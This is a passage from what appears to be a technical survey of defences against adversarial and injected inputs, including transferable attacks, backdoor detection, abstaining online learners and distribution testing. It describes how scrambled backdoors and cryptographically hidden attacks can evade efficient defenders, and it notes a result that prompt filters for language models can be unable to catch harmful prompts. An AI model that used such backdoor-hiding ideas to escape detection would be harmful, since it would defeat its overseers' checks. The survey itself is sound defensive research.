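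The attacker then encrypts the input on which the model failed and sends it half the time. The other half of the inputs are honest and unencrypted. The model errs on at least about a quarter of the inputs it receives, and the defender's flags carry no information. An active defender instead continues the calculation from the state in the input. At level one million this takes only 1,000 more steps, which the defender can do under the encryption.

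The first separation theorem states this for general S. On the constructed task, an active defence that uses about S computation for training and slightly more than √S for each input withstands attackers of size about S. No defence of size S that publishes a fixed model can withstand even attackers not much larger than √S times the computation needed to run the model. The published model must take much less than √S computation to run, because otherwise the defender could include the extra calculation in it.

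The second theorem replaces computing steps with samples. An input's level is the number of different digital signatures provably collected, and each honest sample supplies one or more proofs but only one usable signature. An attacker limited to 2,500 samples can thus produce inputs up to level 2,500, and an input at that level needs an answer at level 2,550. With a training budget of K = 10,000 samples, the active defender keeps 2,500 signatures, then draws 400 fresh samples after the input arrives and takes the missing 50 signatures from them. In general, about √K fresh samples are enough for the defender, while an attacker with only slightly more than √K samples defeats every fixed model trained on K samples.

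The running-time task has neither a transferable attack nor a fixed-model defence when the gap is just below quadratic. The extra calculation needs no training, so it is a small defender that no attacker of size about S can fool. The theorem for classification therefore does not extend to all generative tasks at that gap. Whether the theorem extends to them at a quadratic gap remains open.

Gluch and colleagues connect the result to experiments from 2025, in which Zaremba and colleagues found that language models usually resist attacks better when they use more computation to answer. The connection is loose because the active defender in the first theorem runs a separate calculation once the input arrives, without using its trained model, while a language model reasons with what it has learned. Evidence from other systems is also less favourable. In a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues,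 none of the defences that adapt at test time improved on fixed ones, though all required more computation.

### Backdoors that honest inputs trigger

An attacker who can tamper with the model does not have to alter any input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors whose trigger is an honest sample. The attacker chooses a distribution and an original rule f from a known class. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another rule f* from the class, which gives the wrong label at x* and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

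The defender receives either the original rule with a random input or the altered rule with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received. The random input and the trigger come from the same distribution, so the defender cannot distinguish the two cases by the input alone and has to examine how the rule behaves on it.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can proceed as follows:

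1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the rule it received.
2. Learn a new rule from these examples and use it to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote differs from the received rule's label.

Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which f and f* disagree. The new rule then learns from f's labels alone and usually restores the correct label at the trigger. The defender fails with probability at most about 15dε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.0001 this is 1.5%, but for ε = 0.01 the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

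Christiano and colleagues prove that no method does better than this by more than a constant factor. Detection becomes certain in the limit exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. If the class shatters d equally likely inputs, an attacker can change the label of one without changing the others, and the altered rule is as plausible as the original.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing the original rule, it could make the altered rule look like an ordinary original and the original look altered. In the protocol of the 2024 and 2026 papers, the attacker chooses the inputs but not the honest distribution, so the two settings are not directly comparable.

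A defender can use the same voting method to efficiently defend any class that it can learn efficiently. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker takes a rule whose labels look random, changes one label, and scrambles the code so that it reveals nothing beyond the labels it computes. An efficient defender then does barely better than guessing, although a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always succeed.

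Decision trees are easier to defend than this might suggest. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and returns the label at the leaf it reaches. Suppose inputs are uniformly random bit strings and each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input then goes through 20 or more tests with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. If the original and altered trees apply a and b tests to the trigger, they disagree on every input that gives the same results, which is at least a share 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. For a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in 2^40, a + b must therefore exceed 40. The original tree almost certainly applies fewer than 20 tests, so the altered tree applies more than 20, and the defender can flag any input that goes through that many. This check takes no more computation than running the tree once.

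### How far the hard cases reach

All the hard cases above come from tasks that researchers built for the purpose. In the cats-and-dogs example, the label of a photograph depends on a bit that nobody can read without the secret key. Ordinary photographs have no such bit, and a person can usually name the animal at a glance. No one has proved that a natural task, such as recognising objects or filtering spam, has a transferable attack that small defenders cannot detect. Attacks on image classifiers and language models often transfer from one model to another, but fooling several known models is a much weaker result than fooling every defender of a given size with inputs that look like honest data.

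*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Christiano and colleagues likewise think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled backdoor, though they find it more plausible that a trained network is obscure in a looser sense. A defender may also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game does not get.

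The attack-or-defence theorem covers natural classification tasks, but it doesn't show which of the two a task has. Its proof uses the best mixture of all circuits of a given size, and nobody can carry out the search needed to find it. If a model takes 10^15 operations to train, which is little by current standards, the theorem's condition puts S at about 10^35. Real attackers and defenders are far smaller, and their resources often differ by much less than the quadratic gap in the theorem. Gluch and colleagues leave open whether some classification tasks would have neither a transferable attack nor a defence if the gap were smaller.

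## What it costs not to know the honest distribution

The attacks in the fourth view work because the defender's computing power is limited. A defender with unlimited computing power may still not know the honest distribution P. In 2023, Goel and colleagues introduced a setting for measuring how much worse a defender does without knowing P. It is an online version of PQ learning, in which test inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must respond to each before seeing the next.

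P and the true rule are fixed at the start, and the rule belongs to a known hypothesis class. The following steps then repeat for T inputs:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input of its own choice. If it doesn't, the next input is a fresh draw from P.
2. The learner sees the input and answers 0, answers 1 or abstains.
3. The learner sees the true label.

The attacker must decide whether to inject an input before it sees the fresh draw, but it can inject as many inputs as it likes. Injected inputs carry their true labels. A wrong answer counts as a mistake on any input, while an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was honest. The learner never finds out which inputs were honest. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner therefore cannot calculate its abstention error,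 even afterwards.

In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. A wrong prediction wastes work and abstaining means waiting, but the processor soon receives the right answer in both cases.

A learner of threshold rules loses very little by not knowing P. Suppose the learner, like the robustly-reliable learner, abstains wherever the rules that fit the labels disagree. Among the first n honest inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the true threshold could cause an abstention if it arrived last. All orders of the honest inputs are equally likely, so the nth honest input causes an abstention with probability at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap in which the learner abstains.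 On average, the learner therefore abstains on fewer than 30 of the first million honest inputs. For intervals and most other classes, however, this learner abstains too often, so a useful learner has to risk some mistakes.

### A learner that knows P

A learner that knows P can calculate how much uncertainty the remaining rules leave about fresh honest inputs. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true threshold lies in an interval of width w. A fresh honest input falls in that interval with probability w. The learner measures its uncertainty as 1 + βw, where β is a number it chose in advance.

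For each new input, the learner calculates the uncertainty that each label would leave. If both values exceed three quarters of the current uncertainty, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more uncertainty. If that answer is wrong, the true label removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. With β = 100, the rule works as follows:

| Threshold lies between | Uncertainty now | New input | Left by label 1 | Left by label 0 | Response |
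|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 21 | 0.45 | 6 | 16 | answers 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 21 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | answers either label |
| 0.5 and 0.505 | 1.5 | 0.501 | 1.1 | 1.4 | answers 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.505 | 1.5 | 0.5025 | 1.25 | 1.25 | abstains |

The two values add up to 2 + βw, so both can exceed three quarters of 1 + βw only if w is below 1/β, here 0.01. The learner therefore abstains only in an interval that contains fewer than 1% of honest inputs. The uncertainty starts at 101 and never falls below 1, so the learner can make at most 16 mistakes. If an attacker always sends the midpoint and every answer is wrong, the interval shrinks to 1/128 after seven mistakes, and the learner then abstains.

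Richer classes need more than one probability. Let ρₖ be the probability that the remaining rules shatter k fresh honest draws. For thresholds, ρ₁ is w and ρ₂ is 0. Goel and colleagues' learner tracks one of these probabilities at a time, starting with k = d and reducing k by 1 when ρₖ becomes very small. It makes at most about d² · log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d honest inputs on average. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d.

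Blanchard and colleagues confirmed this in November 2026 by combining all levels in one weighted potential:

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d · ρ_d.

The learner applies the same three-quarters rule to Θ. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

Honest abstentions are rare. If each label would leave rules that shatter the same k draws, then the current rules shatter those k draws together with the new input. An honest input is one more draw from P, so on average this happens with probability ρₖ₊₁. Θ weights ρₖ₊₁ β times as heavily as ρₖ, so the average overlap between the two labels, added up over all levels, is at most Θ/β. An abstention requires an overlap of more than Θ/2, which an honest input produces with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of honest abstentions is therefore at most 2T/β.

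For d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two honest inputs on average. The 2023 bounds give about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions. The learner's bounds hold even if the attacker reacts to everything that has happened so far, because the next honest input is still a fresh draw from P.

The learner must know P extremely well to do this, because some of the relevant probabilities are around T^(−d), or 10^(−60) in this example. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the number of samples needed for a naive estimate grows like T raised to a multiple of d.

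### Why past inputs cannot replace P

A learner that does not know P could try to estimate these probabilities from the inputs it has already seen. To estimate ρ₁, it would remove each input in turn and check whether the other labeled inputs determine the removed input's label. The estimate is the share of inputs whose labels are not determined. If all the inputs were honest, this estimate would be correct on average.

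In the earlier Rejectron example with ten labelled inputs, 0.40 was the largest input with label 0 and 0.60 the smallest with label 1. These are the only two inputs whose labels can't be inferred from the other nine, so the estimate is 2/10 = 0.2, which matches the width of the uncertain interval. If an attacker injects 990 copies of the input at 0.05, the label of each copy can be inferred from the others, so the estimate drops to 2/1,000 even though the interval is as wide as before. A learner with β = 100 would now calculate its uncertainty as 1.2 instead of 21, and would abstain throughout the interval, where a fifth of honest inputs fall. Deleting duplicates would not help, because the attacker could send slightly different inputs instead.

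Blanchard and colleagues replace the average with a weighted count of the subsets of past inputs that the rules can label in every possible way while fitting all the other labels. A subset of size k adds β^k to the total, so the empty set adds 1. In the example, the total is 1 + 2β both before and after the attacker adds the copies. The total does not estimate anything about P, and β is now a small number, such as 0.003.

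The learner again uses the three-quarters rule. Each new input multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, and each mistake removes at least a quarter of it. Since the total never falls below 1, the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes.

The limit on honest abstentions comes from exchangeability, which means that all orders of the honest inputs are equally likely. Blanchard and colleagues prove that in any list of past inputs, at most about 2d/β would make the learner abstain if they came last, however long the list is and whatever the attacker put in it. If the attacker fixed its inputs and their positions in advance, the ith honest input is equally likely to be any of the first i honest inputs, so it causes an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Over the whole stream, these probabilities add up to at most roughly (2d/β) · log T. Giving older inputs more weight in the count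 removes the logarithm for small β.

Mistakes then grow in proportion to βT and honest abstentions in proportion to d/β, so their product stays near dT for any β. Ignoring constants, the product is 10 million when d = 10 and T is a million inputs, so the learner can make about 3,160 mistakes and 3,160 honest abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 100,000 honest abstentions. If the learner sees no label after it abstains, the same tradeoff holds up to constants, apart from a small extra term in the abstentions.

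### Why some cost is unavoidable

Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that not knowing P can worsen results even when d = 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree. Each rule assigns label 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and 0 to all others. For T = 1,000,000, the attack has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. Each block moves one step down the true path and draws its inputs from 1,000 children of the node it has reached. Only one of these children has label 1.

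One randomly chosen block is honest, and the attacker injects all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner cannot tell which one is honest. Until the child with label 1 appears, each new child has that label with probability at least 1/1,000. If the learner answers 0, it is wrong with at least that probability. If it abstains, there is a 1/1,000 chance that the block is honest and the abstention counts. Almost every new child therefore adds at least 1/1,000 to the expected total of mistakes and counted abstentions, and there are hundreds of thousands of new children.

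Their proof gives a lower bound of about 200 on the total number of mistakes and honest abstentions. A learner that knew P could recognise the honest block, answer 0 there until it saw the label 1, and abstain in the other 999 blocks without penalty, so it would make at most one mistake. For any class with d = 1, the known-P bound is 48 mistakes and two honest abstentions.

Thresholds also have VC dimension d = 1, but the cautious learner abstained on fewer than 30 honest inputs without knowing P. So the VC dimension alone does not determine how much worse a learner does when it doesn't know P.

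### From special cases to matching bounds

Goel and colleagues had already shown that learners without P can keep both kinds of error near √T for classes with d = 1 and for rules that assign label 1 inside an axis-parallel box. Heinzler later corrected inaccuracies in their arguments. Edelman and Goel added a result for linear rules in the plane, with errors that grow as T^(2/3).

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Its learner doesn't know which inputs were honest, so for each small set of inputs it runs a copy of a known-P learner that treats the set as a sample from P. At least one copy has a fully honest set, and the learner combines the copies' answers to do nearly as well as the best copy. Balancing the two errors gives about T^(3/4) mistakes and d² · T^(3/4) abstentions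 on honest inputs. For d = 10 and a million inputs, the abstention bound exceeds the number of inputs, so it guarantees nothing.

The weighted count reduces both errors to the order of √(dT) without guessing. Blanchard and colleagues also run d copies of the tree side by side to show that, for some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The error per input is about √(d/T), the same rate as in PQ learning.

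The balanced rate of about 3,160 mistakes leaves out constants, so comparing it with the known-P bound of 480 shows only how the two cases scale. With β = √(d/T), the simpler version of the count guarantees at most about 10,900 mistakes and, if all million inputs are honest, at most about 39,000 abstentions on average. The general lower bound, √(dT)/1024, is only about 3 in this example. For d = 10, it exceeds the known-P bound only beyond about 80 billion inputs. But the known-P bound grows much more slowly than √(dT). If the stream becomes 100 times longer, the known-P bound rises from 480 to 640 mistakes, while √(dT) rises from about 3,160 to 31,600.

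### When the learner has an honest sample

Most defenders considered so far fall between these two cases because they have a sample of honest data but do not know P exactly. Yu and Blanchard's analysis covers a learner with such a sample, provided the attacker fixes its inputs in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs only a sample proportional to d²/ε to make fewer than 5d² · log(1/ε) mistakes while abstaining on at most a fraction 18ε of honest inputs. The required sample size therefore does not grow as T raised to a multiple of d.

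The constants in the proof are so large that, for d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, it requires more than three billion honest inputs and still allows abstention on 18% of honest ones. Edelman and Goel list the sample size needed to approach the known-P guarantees as an open problem.

### Attackers who adapt

An oblivious attacker fixes all its inputs and their positions before the stream begins, while an adaptive attacker can choose each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers and the earlier honest inputs. The errors-only attacker is oblivious if it collects a model's errors beforehand, and adaptive if it keeps looking for new errors as the learner changes.

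The known-P bound covers both kinds of attacker, but the exchangeability argument for the weighted count covers only oblivious ones. That argument requires the injected inputs to stay the same when the honest ones are reordered. An attacker who follows each honest input with a cluster of similar ones violates this requirement, because swapping two honest inputs would also change the injected clusters.

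For some classes, Goel and colleagues solve this problem by instead counting the attackable honest inputs, meaning those on which some choice of injected inputs could make the learner abstain. If few honest inputs are attackable, the attacker's strategy no longer matters. Edelman and Goel point out that an attacker could still stop the honest inputs as soon as a particular one appears. That input would then always come last, so the possible orders of the honest inputs would not be equally likely. They restore the symmetry by adding imaginary honest draws after the end of the stream.

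Yu and Blanchard handle adaptive attackers for classes with a finite reduction dimension, such as linear rules. This dimension limits how many different sets of rules, as judged on any list of inputs, can remain after the learner has fixed a given number of labels. Blanchard and colleagues improved the growth to about √T for a stream of T inputs, but for linear rules in p dimensions their bound on honest abstentions has an extra factor of about p⁵ · log⁵ T. Even in two dimensions, this factor alone is about 16 million when T is one million, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length.

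Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, uses brackets instead. A bracket is a pair of functions that enclose a rule from below and above. If the two functions agree on an input, the rule must give the same label, so the bracket predicts it. Otherwise, the bracket abstains. The learner regularly builds new brackets whose two functions agree on all past inputs. It picks a bracket at random for each answer, giving less weight to those that have made mistakes. The method works against adaptive attackers for linear rules and for neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. It needs a limit on the number of brackets and on the VC dimension of the functions that form them.

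Montasser also allows false labels. The earlier results exclude them, except for Heinzler's analysis of thresholds, which allows random label errors. If labels can be arbitrary, the learner makes at most about T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best rule in the class and abstains on a similar number of honest inputs.

The table compares the bounds for truthful labels when P is unknown and the two kinds of error are balanced. It leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the class.

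| Source | Rules covered | Attacker | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1; boxes | adaptive | √T |
| Edelman and Goel | linear rules in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | any finite VC dimension | oblivious | T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | any finite VC dimension | oblivious | √T |
| Blanchard and colleagues | finite reduction dimension | adaptive | √T |
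| Montasser | limited number of brackets | adaptive | √T |

Nobody has proved that a learner that does not know P can keep both errors well below T against adaptive attackers for every class of finite VC dimension. Yu and Blanchard expect that it can, and no known lower bound rules it out.

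## How many samples a comparison needs, and which differences count

Learners in the online setting usually see the true label after each input, but many defenders never see test labels and can only compare the test inputs with honest data. The number of inputs they need depends on what they know about P and which differences they have to find.

In identity testing, the tester has a complete description of P and draws samples from Q. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) requires the tester to accept if Q equals P and to reject if the total variation distance between them is at least ε, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. In closeness testing, the tester has only samples from both distributions. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015) describes this as testing whether the same entity generated two data sets. A defender with a training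 set and a batch of test inputs faces a closeness testing problem.

A closeness tester can work by counting how often each item appears in equally large samples from P and Q. If an item appears X times in the sample from P and Y times in the sample from Q, the tester calculates (X − Y)² − X − Y, which averages about 0 if both distributions give the item the same probability, and more if they don't. The tester in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) rescales this number for each item, adds up the results and rejects if the total is large. An item that appears only once across both samples contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so only items that appear at least twice affect the total.

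If there are N possible items, identity testing takes about √N/ε² samples. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) proved that closeness testing takes about the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε². For a million items and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 samples for identity testing and 215,000 for closeness testing, ignoring constants.

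### Why the full comparison fails for large inputs

Inputs of n bits can take N = 2^n values, so testing whether they are uniform takes about √N = 2^(n/2) samples. For n = 100 that is about 10^15 samples, which a defender collecting a million inputs per second would need 36 years to gather.

For continuous data, no finite number of samples is enough. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and an attacker draws a billion numbers from P and then sends only those, each equally often. The attacker's distribution Q is at distance 1 from P, because P gives any finite set of numbers probability 0. But the defender's sample looks like a sample from P until a number repeats, which takes tens of thousands of draws. The attacker can delay the first repeat for as long as it likes by starting with more numbers.

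### The price of accepting small differences

An identity tester is only required to accept Q if Q equals the reference distribution exactly. A defender's reference is usually a model learned from samples, so honest data will differ from it slightly, and the tester may reject that data. Canonne and colleagues give imprecise measurements and contaminated data as further reasons an exact match is unrealistic.

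A tolerant tester must accept if the distance is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least ε₂. Canonne and colleagues prove that tolerant identity testing takes at least about

√N/ε₂² + (N/log N) · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

Their tester needs at most about log N times as many. Their distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all items, which is twice the total variation distance. The table shows the formula's values, leaving out its constant, for a million items and a tester that must reject at a total variation distance of 0.25.

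| Total variation distance the tester must accept | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.005 | 7,000 |
| 0.05 | 33,000 |
| 0.125 | 76,000 |

Allowing a very small tolerance requires no extra samples. For a million items, this tolerance is a total variation distance of about 0.0005. But a defender would need on the order of a trillion honest samples to estimate P that accurately by counting items.

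With 100 bits, a test that must accept distances up to half of ε₂ needs about 10^28 samples instead of about 10^15. Du and colleagues note that an untrusted prover can reduce the number of samples needed to check the distance from uniform to about √N, which is still about 10^15.

Tolerance can also let an attack go undetected. A tester that tolerates a distance of α, like a tolerant TDS learner, must accept a source in which the attacker supplies a share α of the inputs. A tester without tolerance can look for such an attack, but the number of samples it needs to detect a distance of ε grows with 1/ε². Finding an attack that makes up 1% of the inputs can therefore take 10,000 times as many samples as finding one that makes up all of them.

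The defender's supposedly honest data may also include samples that aren't genuine. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, study a source in which only a share λ of the samples is genuine. Samples alone aren't enough to determine the distribution of the genuine ones. For example, if the genuine samples are all even numbers and the others are all odd, an equal mixture can be uniform even though the genuine part is not.

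Black and Ye therefore let the tester ask an expert whether a chosen sample is genuine. For a million items, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, the obvious method is to collect about 8,000 samples and have the expert check them all. If the tester instead collects a million samples and chooses which ones to check, the expert needs to check only about 64, again ignoring constants.

### Testing against a limited set of distinguishers

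In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto propose to look only for differences that matter to the task. They fix a set F of distinguishers, each of which answers 1 or 0 on any input. The fooling distance between P and Q is the largest difference that any of them shows:

dist_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)|.

If F contains every possible function, the fooling distance is the total variation distance. With a smaller F, it can be 0 even for very different distributions.

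Bun and colleagues give the example of medical records with many yes-or-no features, from patients who share a disease. Suppose the features are uniformly distributed in the general population. Testing whether they are exactly uniform among the patients would take too many records. But a doctor may only want to know whether some small decision tree picks out a group that is more common among the patients than in the general population, so the distinguishers are all decision trees up to a certain size.

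If the defender knows P, the test is simple:

1. For each f in F, find the share of test inputs on which f = 1.
2. Reject if any of these shares differs from P(f = 1) by more than ε/2.
3. Otherwise accept.

The tester can use the same sample for all the distinguishers. If it estimates every share to within ε/2, it accepts when Q equals P and rejects when the fooling distance is above ε. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² gives this accuracy with probability 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension of F.

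For a finite F, one can calculate a sufficient number directly. With m samples, the estimate for one distinguisher is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2·exp(−mε²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding this up over K distinguishers shows that

m = 2 · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

samples are enough. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and each distinguisher requires some of the bits to be 1, some to be 0, and ignores the rest. There are 3^100 such distinguishers, and their VC dimension is 100. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 23,000 samples, compared with 10^15 for the full comparison.

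Even very large sets of distinguishers need relatively few samples. There are roughly 2^10,000 circuits with 1,000 gates, and about 1.4 million samples are enough to test against all of them at once. The hidden attacks in the fourth view would still pass, no matter how many samples the defender drew.

A defender who has only samples of P can estimate the shares on both sides. Estimating each to within ε/4 takes about 93,000 samples from each source in the 100-bit example. Tolerating small differences also takes relatively few samples, because the samples can be used to estimate the fooling distance itself. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes the same advantage for a closely related distance, whereas total variation distance cannot in general be estimated from finite samples.

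A small F can sometimes capture the full total variation distance, because the probabilities that P and Q give to a single set, the inputs more probable under P than under Q, differ by exactly that distance. If both distributions have a simple known form, such as a constant density on each leaf of a small decision tree, this set is also simple, but an attacker has no reason to choose a source of that form.

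### Bounds that depend on the honest distribution

The VC bound covers every possible P, but some distributions are easier to test against. Rademacher complexity takes this into account. It measures how closely the best distinguisher in F can match random coin tosses, one for each of m inputs drawn from P, averaged over many repetitions of the draw and the tosses. If even the best distinguisher does little better than chance, the shares in a sample are reliable. This can happen even for a very rich F if P almost always produces one of a few inputs.

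Bun and colleagues prove that if the complexity at m is at most ε/16, about m samples plus a term of order log(1/δ)/ε² are enough. If the complexity at m is above 4ε and m is not too small, every tester needs at least about √m samples.

The lower bound again comes from counting repeats. Suppose we draw m honest inputs from P, split them into two halves by coin tosses, and let Q be the uniform distribution on one half. With far fewer than √m samples from Q, the tester probably sees no repeats, so the sample looks like one from P. But F contains a distinguisher that matches the coin tosses and so separates the two halves. The uniform distribution on at least one half must therefore be far from P.

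The number of samples needed can be close to √m or close to m, which is much larger, depending on the set of distinguishers. For unions of k intervals, identity testing takes about √k/ε² samples, or 10,000 when k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. For certain other sets with VC dimension about d·log d, a tester that must work for every P needs a number of samples proportional to d.

### Links to learning and verification

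Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced testable learning in 2023 for learners that work only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. The learner receives labelled samples and either rejects them or returns a rule whose error is within ε of the lowest error of any rule in the class. It must rarely reject if the inputs do follow that distribution. Unlike in TDS learning, the training and test inputs come from the same source.

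Bun and colleagues turn any such learner into a tester. For each example, the tester tosses a coin, and on heads it draws an input from Q and labels it 1. On tails, it draws an input from P and labels it 0. The lowest error that any distinguisher in F can reach on these examples is

½ − ½ · dist_F(P, Q).

A fooling distance of 0.2 means that the best distinguisher is wrong on 40% of the examples. The tester runs the learner on the examples and rejects if the learner rejects or returns a rule with an error clearly below one half.

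Identity testing can also be used for PAC verification. An untrusted prover sends a rule and a complete description of the labelled data. The verifier checks that no rule in the class does better on the described data, then compares the description with its own labelled samples. For this comparison it uses one distinguisher per rule, which outputs 1 if that rule mislabels the example. If the fooling distance is at most ε/2, each rule's error on the description is within ε/2 of its error on the real data, so the error of the prover's rule is within ε of the lowest in the class.

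### From fooling distance to errors

Suppose the model h and the true rule c both belong to the hypothesis class, and let D be the set of inputs on which they disagree. The model's error rate is P(D) on honest inputs and Q(D) on test inputs. The defender does not know c and cannot identify D, but D is one of the sets on which two rules in the class disagree. If F contains a distinguisher for every such set, P(D) and Q(D) differ by at most the fooling distance, so

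error under Q ≤ error under P + dist_F(P, Q).

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) derives its measure of distance in this way. If a model errs on 1% of P and the fooling distance is at most 5%, the model errs on at most 6% of Q. The defender can establish this bound without test labels.

The distinguishers must be able to pick out the regions where two rules disagree, which can be more complicated than the rules themselves. Two linear rules in the plane usually disagree on a pair of wedges, but a linear distinguisher only compares the two sides of a line. A linear classifier can therefore miss a harmful cluster that Rejectron would find.

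The choice of distinguishers also determines which harmless differences the defender rejects. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, with a true threshold of 0.50 and a model threshold of 0.51, so the model errs on 1% of honest inputs. The training data show that the true threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.52. The table compares three sources: the errors-only attacker, who sends inputs between 0.50 and 0.51; a sender who repeats 0.80; and a source of only those numbers whose sixth decimal digit is even.

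| Sets that the distinguishers recognise | Errors only | 0.80 repeated | Even sixth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sets (total variation distance) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disagreements between any two thresholds | 0.99 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Disagreements between the model and any threshold | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.000001 |
| Disagreements between the model and thresholds that fit the training data | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
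| Model's error rate on the source | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Every set of distinguishers detects the errors-only attacker, and the bound is exact because 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. If the defender knows P, about 170 inputs are enough to estimate the share in every interval to within 0.25 with 99% probability. The errors-only attacker easily fails such a test because it puts all of its inputs in an interval that should hold 1% of them.

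Without the training labels, one cannot tell that the repeated input is harmless, as in the comparison of Rejectron and URejectron. The change in the sixth digit moves half of the probability without affecting the model's error rate, and threshold distinguishers barely detect it.

The bound depends on the true rule being in the class. Otherwise, the set of errors may match no disagreement between two rules, and the errors-only attacker can pass with a small fooling distance. Mansour and colleagues give a bound for this case with four terms:

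- the distance between P and Q,
- how often the model disagrees, on P, with the best rule for P,
- how often the best rules for P and Q disagree on P,
- the lowest error that any rule in the class reaches on Q.

A defender can estimate the first two from training data and unlabelled test inputs. The last two depend on the test labels.

### What a small distance leaves open

The inequality holds for any Q, including the uniform distribution over the batch the defender received. It therefore limits the share of errors in the batch even when an attacker chose each input, as long as the true rule is in the class and the defender can estimate P well enough.

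The fooling distance cannot be used to certify a single input. Suppose the batch contains one input, and each distinguisher checks whether a value lies between two thresholds, which can be set anywhere. A very short interval around the input then contains the whole batch and almost none of P's probability, so the fooling distance is close to 1 even if the input was drawn from P.

A small distance for a large batch also doesn't rule out attacks on individual inputs. Suppose the errors-only attacker supplies 2% of the inputs and the rest are honest. The fooling distance is about 0.02, and the overall error rate rises from 1% to about 3%. A defender who accepts distances up to 0.05 will accept the batch, even though the model will get all of the attacker's inputs wrong.

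A check that looks only for relevant differences can still need many samples. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies testers that check whether a function has some property, such as never falling from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Each tester is designed for a particular distribution, such as the uniform one, and may abstain on any other. For unions of k intervals, the paper's tester needs about 1/ε⁴ samples and queries to the function, regardless of k. A tester that must always answer, on any distribution, needs at least about √k.

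Being allowed to abstain helps much less for monotonicity, the property in the example. If the tester must fix its queries in advance, about √n queries are enough when the n input bits are guaranteed to be uniform. A tester that may abstain when the bits are not uniform still needs at least about 2^(n^(1/4)) queries.

A test that needs few samples can still be slow. In the 100-bit example, 23,000 samples are enough, but the simple procedure checks 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) distinguishers. Bun and colleagues' general bounds cover only the number of samples and leave open which distributions and sets of distinguishers allow an efficient test.

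## How much computation the check takes

Rejectron needs few samples but can take far too long to run. In each round it searches for the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, which usually no rule fits perfectly. A computer can quickly find a linear rule (a halfspace) that fits the data perfectly if one exists, but finding the one with the fewest errors when none does is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works. Klivans and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that Rejectron needs this search even if P is as simple as a Gaussian. Measuring a distance between P and Q that is restricted to a hypothesis class doesn't avoid the problem, because all known algorithms for such distances take exponential time even for linear rules.

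### Reliable learning

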